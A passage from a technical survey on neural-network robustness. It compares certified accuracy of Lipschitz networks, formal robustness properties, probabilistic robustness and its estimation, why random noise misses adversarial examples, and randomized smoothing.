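Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL Large has the lowest certified accuracy at 36/255 and the highest at 108/255. The choice of radius can therefore reverse a ranking even within one norm.

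The ImageNet results are lower:

| Network | Generated images | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius. They claim a 3% improvement at 36/255, but LipNeXt leads BRONet with generated images by only 0.5 points. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points, with a network about 40 times as large.

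These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an l2 change of 36/255 spread evenly across them moves each by only about 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. An l2 certificate at this radius does not guarantee robustness throughout the usual l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, because that ball contains changes with an l2 length of up to 1.74.

Certified accuracy is also much lower than accuracy under attack. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues keeps 86.06% accuracy under attack at an l2 radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The gap may arise partly because attacks miss some adversarial examples and partly because certificates are smaller than the true radii. The networks also differ, and Lipschitz certificates require a known constant, which rules out many successful designs. Brau and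 colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Four properties to verify

A verifier needs an exact statement to prove, and researchers have called several different statements "robustness". *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four. Each concerns all inputs x within ε of a given input x̂.

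| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | the correct class has the highest score at x |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | the score of the correct class at x is above η |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | the scores at x and x̂ differ by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | the scores at x and x̂ differ by at most L times the distance between x and x̂ |

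LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), because no input in the ball is farther than ε from x̂. The converse is false. A score that rises from 0 to 0.1 within a distance of 0.0001 and then stays level meets SR with δ = 0.1 but violates LR with L = 1. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) relies on the same one-way relation between a fixed limit and a Lipschitz limit in tests of a drone's controller.

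Casadio and colleagues add that some models meet SR but do not meet LR for any L. This is true of functions such as the square root near 0, but not of ReLU networks, which meet LR everywhere once L is large enough.

If the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, SCR implies CR, since at most one class can have a probability above one half. Neither SCR nor CR implies SR or LR, or follows from either of them. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% chance of being a 7. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% may switch the label to 9, which violates CR but can still satisfy SR because the scores barely move. A change that raises it to 91% doesn't change the label but violates SR for any small δ.

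If no score moves by more than δ, the margin falls by at most 2δ. SR(ε, δ) therefore implies CR(ε) at every correctly labelled input with a margin above 2δ. By the certified-radius formula, LR(ε, L) implies CR(ε) at every correctly labelled input with a margin above 2εL.

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, each time with a different property as the training goal. They ran a verifier on 200 test images with ε = 0.1 in l-infinity, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

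| Training goal | CR, clothing | SR, clothing | CR, signs | SR, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| SCR | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SR | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| LR | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

No network satisfied LR at any image, yet training for LR was the best way to achieve SR and CR. Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify. Part of LR training's advantage may come from the chosen parameters, because with ε = 0.1 and L = 10, LR limits score changes to 1, while SR allows changes of up to δ = 10. SCR training may have produced poor results because these networks output scores between −100 and 100, not probabilities, so a score above 0.52 does not mean that the class has the highest score.

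LR and SR make sense as requirements at every input, but CR has to fail near a decision boundary. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that LR at every input is the same as Lipschitz continuity with constant L, whatever the value of ε. As in the constant-only result, the proof divides a straight line between two inputs into steps shorter than ε. Each step changes the scores by at most L times its length, so the total change is at most L times the distance between the inputs. This limits how fast the scores can change but doesn't force them to be constant, as the same argument does for labels.

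At a single input, LR is much weaker than Lipschitz continuity. For example, let f(x) = x when x is rational and f(x) = 0 otherwise. This function satisfies LR at 0 with L = 1 for every ε, but it is discontinuous at every other point.

### Stable networks larger than the ones in training

A network with a large certified radius can exist outside the set of networks that a training method searches. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove a theorem of this kind in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and units per layer.

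The theorem concerns particular tasks. There is an infinite collection of labelling functions f, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every point of a cube with at least two dimensions. For each f, and for any norm and any ε > 0, there is an infinite family of data distributions with the following property. Choose any network dimensions, a failure probability p and a number q, and draw at least

C · max(p⁻³, (qW)^(3/2))

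training and validation points in total. Here C is a constant, and W is the product, over the hidden layers, of the number of units plus one. With probability above 1 − p, three things are then true:

1. Some network of the chosen dimensions minimises the training cost and labels all the training and validation points correctly.
2. For every network of those dimensions, there are at least q data points at which one and the same change, shorter than ε and confined to at most two input coordinates, makes the output wrong by at least 1/2.
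3. Another ReLU network, with different dimensions, is correct throughout a small l-infinity ball around every data point.

For example, a network with one hidden layer of 99 units has W = 100. With q = 100 and p = 0.01, both terms in the maximum equal one million, so the theorem applies to samples of at least C million points.

The second statement implies a large Lipschitz constant. If the network outputs the correct label at x, and the correct label is the same after the change, the output moves by at least 1/2 over a distance shorter than ε, so the Lipschitz constant must exceed 1/(2ε), or 500 for ε = 0.001. The network is still continuous and therefore robust at x, but only in a tiny open neighbourhood.

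Bastounis and colleagues describe this as a paradox in which stable and accurate networks exist but modern algorithms do not find them. However, the second statement covers every network of the given dimensions, including any that adversarial training could produce, so the algorithms are not the cause. As with the radius, the order of the quantifiers matters. For each data set, some network size allows stability, but no single size works for all data sets. The theorem does not apply if a developer enlarges the network fast enough as the data grow.

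The stability guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem guarantees the third network's correctness only up to a radius of (Cm/p)⁻⁴, where m is the larger of the numbers of training and validation points. With C = 1, p = 0.01 and half a million points of each kind, this radius is about 1.6 × 10⁻³¹, which is too small a change for any camera or ordinary computer to register.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the instability to features that correlate well with the correct label in the data but that a small change can alter. The theorem uses distributions constructed to suit f and ε, so it does not show that natural images contain such features, though they may. It also guarantees very little distance between differently labelled points, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in l-infinity.

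## Probabilistic robustness

Fixed-radius robustness fails at an input if even one image in the surrounding ball gets a different label, however rare such images are. Hornischer proposes a definition that takes their rarity into account. For each input s, choose a probability distribution M_s that makes inputs near s likely and distant ones unlikely, such as a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on s. Also choose a threshold τ, for example 0.7. A behaviour φ is robust at s if a random draw from M_s shows φ with probability above τ:

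□φ holds at s if M_s(φ) > τ.

It follows that ◇φ holds at s if M_s(φ) ≥ 1 − τ. With τ = 0.7, "yes" is robust where more than 70% of random draws get that answer, and possible where at least 30% do.

Hornischer also applies the definition to language models, which generate text partly at random. Given the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris", a model robustly mentions Paris if the probability that its answer mentions Paris is above τ. The prompt stays fixed, so this version also works when every prompt is an isolated point.

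### Noise on the 10,000-pixel image

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes each pixel of the image with margin 10. The weighted sum then varies with standard deviation 100σ, because ‖w‖₂ = 100. The answer stays "yes" with probability Φ(10/(100σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. (This ignores the limits on pixel values.)

| Noise per pixel, σ | Typical l2 length of the noise | Chance that "yes" becomes "no" | Robust for τ = 0.7? |
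|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | yes |
| 0.03 | 3 | about 1 in 2,300 | yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | 16% | yes |
| 0.3 | 30 | 37% | no |

A chosen change of just over 0.001 per pixel, with an l2 length of about 0.1, always changes the label. Random noise of 0.03 per pixel is about thirty times as large but almost never does. Random changes to 10,000 pixels mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, while the chosen changes all push it in the same direction.

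### Why weak factivity is enough

Under this definition, a behaviour can be robust at an input where it does not occur. For example, a classifier might output "yes" at every number except 1. Adding Gaussian noise to 1 gives a different number with probability 1, so "yes" is robust at 1 even though the classifier outputs "no" there.

Trained networks can also mislabel an input while correctly labelling almost all of the ball around it. Huang and colleagues use a version of the definition that samples uniformly from a norm ball, and measure the share of the ball that gets the correct label. For 4.18% of the CIFAR-10 images that a network called RegNetX mislabels, the network gives the correct label to more than 99% of the l-infinity ball of radius 52.86/255 around the image.

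Theorem 2 still applies because its proof needs only weak factivity, the assumption that □◇φ and □φ each imply ◇φ for every trustworthy φ. The proof reaches a contradiction at an input where □¬φ and □◇φ both hold, because □◇φ implies ◇φ, which is the negation of □¬φ. It uses the implication from □φ to ◇φ only for the final equivalence.

If τ is at least 1/2, then □φ implies ◇φ, because a probability above τ is also above 1 − τ. For the other implication, Hornischer requires the distributions to be coherent, meaning that if ¬φ has probability above τ at s, then a draw from M_s has probability at most τ of landing on an input where ¬φ has probability τ or less. The distributions are always coherent if each one gives its own centre a probability of at least 1 − τ.

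Hornischer's corollary covers finite sets of inputs and thresholds τ from 1/2 to 1. If weak factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure all hold, no trustworthy behaviour has a probability between 1 − τ and τ (inclusive) at any input. With τ = 0.7, a trustworthy "yes" would need a probability above 70% or below 30% around every input.

Gaussian noise, Hornischer's example, gives its centre probability zero and may not be coherent. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the classifier answers "yes" between −1.06 and 1.06. The probability of "yes" is about 0.711 at 0, just above 0.7, but it is below 0.7 at numbers more than about 0.21 from 0. Noise moves 0 at least that far about 83% of the time, so □◇"no" holds at 0 but ◇"no" does not. Weak factivity is therefore an extra assumption for Gaussian noise, even on a fine grid of numbers.

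### An example with two inputs

To show that a behaviour can be non-trivial under this definition, Hornischer describes a system with two inputs, a and b, and τ = 2/3, where the behaviour p occurs only at a.

| Centre | Probability of drawing a | Probability of drawing b | Is p robust? | Is ¬p robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | yes | no |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | no | no |

If p is the only trustworthy behaviour, the Robustness principle holds because p is robust at a. Weak factivity holds because each input has probability at least 1/3 at itself. Since ¬p is not robust anywhere, p ∨ □¬p is equivalent to p, so Moore-closure holds. But p has probability 1/2 at b, which is between 1/3 and 2/3, so p is not trivial. The Countermodels condition fails because p is absent at b but not robustly absent anywhere.

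This is a serious defect, because Countermodels fails for p itself. If p were the label "7", no image would clearly not be a 7. Adding a third input removes it. Let a be a clear 7, b a borderline image and c a clear 2, and let the network answer "7" only at a. A draw from a or c returns the same image with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, while a draw from b returns a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then "7" is robust at a, robustly absent at c and neither at b. Countermodels holds for the label and fails only for the no-trick sentence, as it does for the 10,000-pixel classifier under the open-neighbourhood definition.

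### Which classifiers pass everywhere

Hornischer considers probabilistic robustness a promising intermediate notion. It allows non-trivial behaviour, but it is hard to meet at every input, because a "yes" close to the decision boundary may fail when many random draws around the input land on the other side. In the 10,000-pixel example with σ = 0.03 and τ = 0.7, "yes" is robust only at margins above about 1.57, and some "yes" inputs fail for any τ above 1/2.

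A classifier can be robust for only one of its labels if the other label's region is narrow compared with the noise. Suppose it answers "no" only between −0.1 and 0.1, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Wherever the input starts, adding noise puts it in that interval at most 8% of the time. For τ = 0.7, the classifier is therefore robust at every input it labels "yes" and at none it labels "no".

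If both labels must be robust wherever they occur, then again only constant classifiers qualify on a connected space. Under Gaussian noise, the probability of "yes" varies continuously with the input. A classifier that gives both answers would need this probability to be above τ at every "yes" input and below 1 − τ at every "no" input. For τ ≥ 1/2, the probability would then equal 1/2 at some input, and neither label would be robust there. The definition is therefore more useful for measuring robustness at particular inputs than as a requirement on all of them.

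A fixed threshold also causes a problem known from the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket will very probably lose, but one is certain to win. Similarly, a classifier can show two behaviours robustly without robustly showing both together. If each has probability 0.75 and τ = 2/3, the probability of both may be only 0.5. This cannot happen under the open-neighbourhood definition, because the intersection of two open sets is open. Hornischer suggests adapting Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, which requires a high probability to stay high when further relevant information arrives.

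### Estimating a very small probability

Machine-learning researchers usually report the probability itself. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define it for any property that can be written as a function s(x), where s(x) ≥ 0 means that the network violates the property at x. Given a distribution p of inputs, their measure is

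P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from p.

For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. For a network that steers one aircraft away from another, s(x) can represent a decision that leads to a collision. Webb and colleagues argue that some risk is acceptable in most applications, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a limit.

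A violation probability of zero does not always mean that no violation exists, although some work treats it as equivalent to a formal proof. For example, a classifier that answers "no" only at 1 has an adversarial example there that random draws never find. If the network is continuous and samples are drawn uniformly from a norm ball, the only exceptions are ties between class scores, because a wrong label anywhere else extends over a small ball that random draws can hit. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the probability adds information when adversarial examples exist, since it indicates how likely a random draw is to hit one.

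Plain sampling is too slow for rare violations. With σ = 0.01, the 10,000-pixel image would need more than 10²³ draws on average to produce a single "no". Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of common ones:

1. Draw a set of inputs and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the fraction with the highest values, for example the top tenth, and record that fraction.
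3. Copy the survivors until the set is full again, then move each copy at random without letting its value of s fall below the new minimum.
4. Repeat until s reaches 0, and multiply the recorded fractions.

If each level keeps a tenth of the inputs, 24 levels are enough to estimate a probability of 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The method also finds inputs that violate the property, which prove that it can fail. If the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the program stops and reports zero, but this is a statistical conclusion and does not prove that no violations exist.

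Huang and colleagues ask only whether the share of wrong labels in a norm ball is below a tolerance. They prove that even this yes-or-no question is PP-complete, which makes a fast exact method unlikely, so they use sampling. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a verifier could usually prove robustness only at l-infinity radii below 2/255. With a tolerance of 0.1% wrong labels, 70% of the balls passed at a radius of 18.49/255. With a tolerance of 1%, a larger network, ResNet18, passed on more than 90% of test images at radii below 12.75/255.

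Their error guarantee is too optimistic because it uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result instead of √(p(1 − p)). With a tolerance of 1%, their formulas give 891 draws, and a ball with exactly 1% wrong labels passes about a third of the time instead of the stated 0.1%. A ball with 2% wrong labels passes only about 0.3% of the time, so the mistake matters mainly when the share of wrong labels is close to the tolerance.

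### Training for probabilistic robustness

Training for probabilistic robustness replaces the worst-case loss of adversarial training with a statistic of the losses under random noise. Robey and colleagues (2022) use the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the noise samples, those with the highest losses. It equals the ordinary average when the fraction includes every sample and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks toward zero.

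Training that ignores a small share of wrong labels among an image's noisy copies can also ignore a wrong label on the image itself. For example, if a loss penalises an image only when more than 10% of its noisy copies get the wrong label, the network can mislabel the original without being penalised. This is the same failure of Factivity, but in a training method. Bungert and colleagues (2023) analysed probabilistically robust learning geometrically, identified flaws in the original formulation and proposed a modified one.

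*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. It measures the probability that a noisy copy of an input gets the correct label, so a classifier that always gives the same label scores well only on inputs from that class. In most cases, adversarial training improved this probability more than methods designed to raise it, and it also gave better resistance to attacks. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

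If the label is correct throughout a ball, it is correct with probability 1 under every distribution on that ball. But a high probability of a correct label under one distribution does not guarantee a correct label throughout the ball. The 10,000-pixel image, for example, keeps its correct label under nearly all random noise but loses it under well-chosen changes.

### Large random noise and small chosen changes

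Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why this combination is common in high dimensions. Suppose an image is at l2 distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and a random change comes evenly from the l2 ball of radius δ ≥ ε. They prove that the change crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

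For n = 10,000 and δ = 10ε, this probability is less than one in 10²², so random changes ten times as long as the shortest successful attack would practically never reveal it.

Their next model also draws the images at random. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. If the images are evenly spread, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, their bounds imply the following:

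- The classifier labels at least 99.9998% of images correctly, although the balls overlap.
- For at least 99.9998% of images, some change of l2 length 0.1 or less produces a wrong label.
- A random change from the ball of radius 0.5 produces a wrong label at most 0.4% of the time.

All three follow from concentration of measure, which puts almost every image about ε from the decision boundary and keeps random changes from moving the image far toward that boundary.

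This effect requires a positive margin. In another model, each class fills half of a ball and the flat faces touch, so there is no margin between them. As n grows, typical images lie closer to the boundary, and the probability that random noise changes the label does not shrink to zero. This probability approaches 1/4 when the random changes are as long as the ball's radius. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin is why random tests miss the instability.

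In their experiments, they first attacked each image by moving it in the direction that increases the loss fastest. They then tried 2,000 random changes on every image for which the attack had fooled the network. The table gives results on test images. For the first three datasets, the networks distinguished two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Fooled by the attack | Fooled by random changes 2 times as long | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
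|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

An image is included in the percentages for random changes if any one of its 2,000 changes fooled the network, so a single random change is much less likely to succeed than those percentages suggest. For one picture of a cat, 4.15% of the random changes fooled the network, and for one picture of an aeroplane, only 0.2% did.

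These results support the qualitative claim but not the exact formula. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With that many values, the formula implies that random changes ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cause at most 0.02% of images to fail in 2,000 tries, but the observed figure was 40.57%. One likely reason is that the attack searched in only one direction and overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about five-eighths of the attack's length, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

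Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training. The noise did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability to attacks, and large noise lowered their accuracy considerably.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can still provide a guarantee against chosen changes, but for a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues (2019) developed this idea, called randomized smoothing. From a base classifier f, it builds a smoothed classifier g that outputs the label f gives most often under Gaussian noise:

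g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η has standard deviation σ in every pixel.

Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B < p_A. Then g outputs A at every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With two classes, p_B can be 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

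The two-class formula follows from how quickly the probability of A can fall as x moves. For a given starting probability p_A, it falls fastest when the region labelled A has a flat boundary and x moves straight towards that boundary. In that case, a move of length r lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The probability stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so A remains the most common label.

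For the 10,000-pixel image with σ = 0.03, p_A is Φ(10/3) and the radius is 0.03 × 10/3 = 0.1, which is also the true radius. In practice, a program has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "yes", then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 0.074.

The formula also converts Hornischer's threshold into a distance. If "yes" is robust at an input under Gaussian noise with a threshold τ of at least 1/2, the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" at every point closer than σΦ⁻¹(τ) to that input. For τ = 0.7 and σ = 0.03, this distance is about 0.016.

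The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to f. Suppose the waves of the sine-wave classifier, which outputs "yes" on about a fifth of the inputs, continue beyond 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then covers many waves, so "no" is the most common output around every input. The smoothed classifier therefore always outputs "no", although the original is as unstable as before. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of each input. The network also has to stay accurate under that noise.

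Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is true of searching for adversarial examples with noise of a fixed total length, because the noise per pixel shrinks as n grows. Randomized smoothing does not need to find an adversarial example. The number of samples it needs depends on R/σ, and n does not appear in the formula. With σ = 0.03, a thousand draws certified most of the true radius in the example. With σ = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.09 would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ draws. Larger noise reduces the number of draws needed, but it can make the network less accurate.

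### Chance and intent

Probabilistic robustness suits disturbances that do not depend on the classifier, such as electronic noise in a camera. The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system runs. At 30 frames per second, a failure rate of 1 in 2,300 means a wrong answer about every 77 seconds if the noise in each frame is independent. A threshold of 0.7 would be far too low for such a system, unless it combined many frames before acting.

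The distribution also has to match the disturbance. Huang and colleagues mention raindrops on a lens and changes in light, which alter many neighbouring pixels together. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so a high score under Gaussian noise is weak evidence of robustness to rain. Sutton and colleagues likewise suggest that random pixel noise affects image classifiers differently from natural changes in the environment. Engineers can instead sample from recorded or simulated disturbances, since Webb and colleagues' method works with any distribution that can be sampled.

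A low probability of error does not protect a classifier from an attacker who can choose the change, because the attacker needs only one adversarial example, however rare. Even an attacker limited to random noise would fool the 10,000-pixel classifier after about 2,300 attempts on average. To defend against attackers, a developer needs a guarantee that covers every allowed change, such as a certified radius for the classifier in use.
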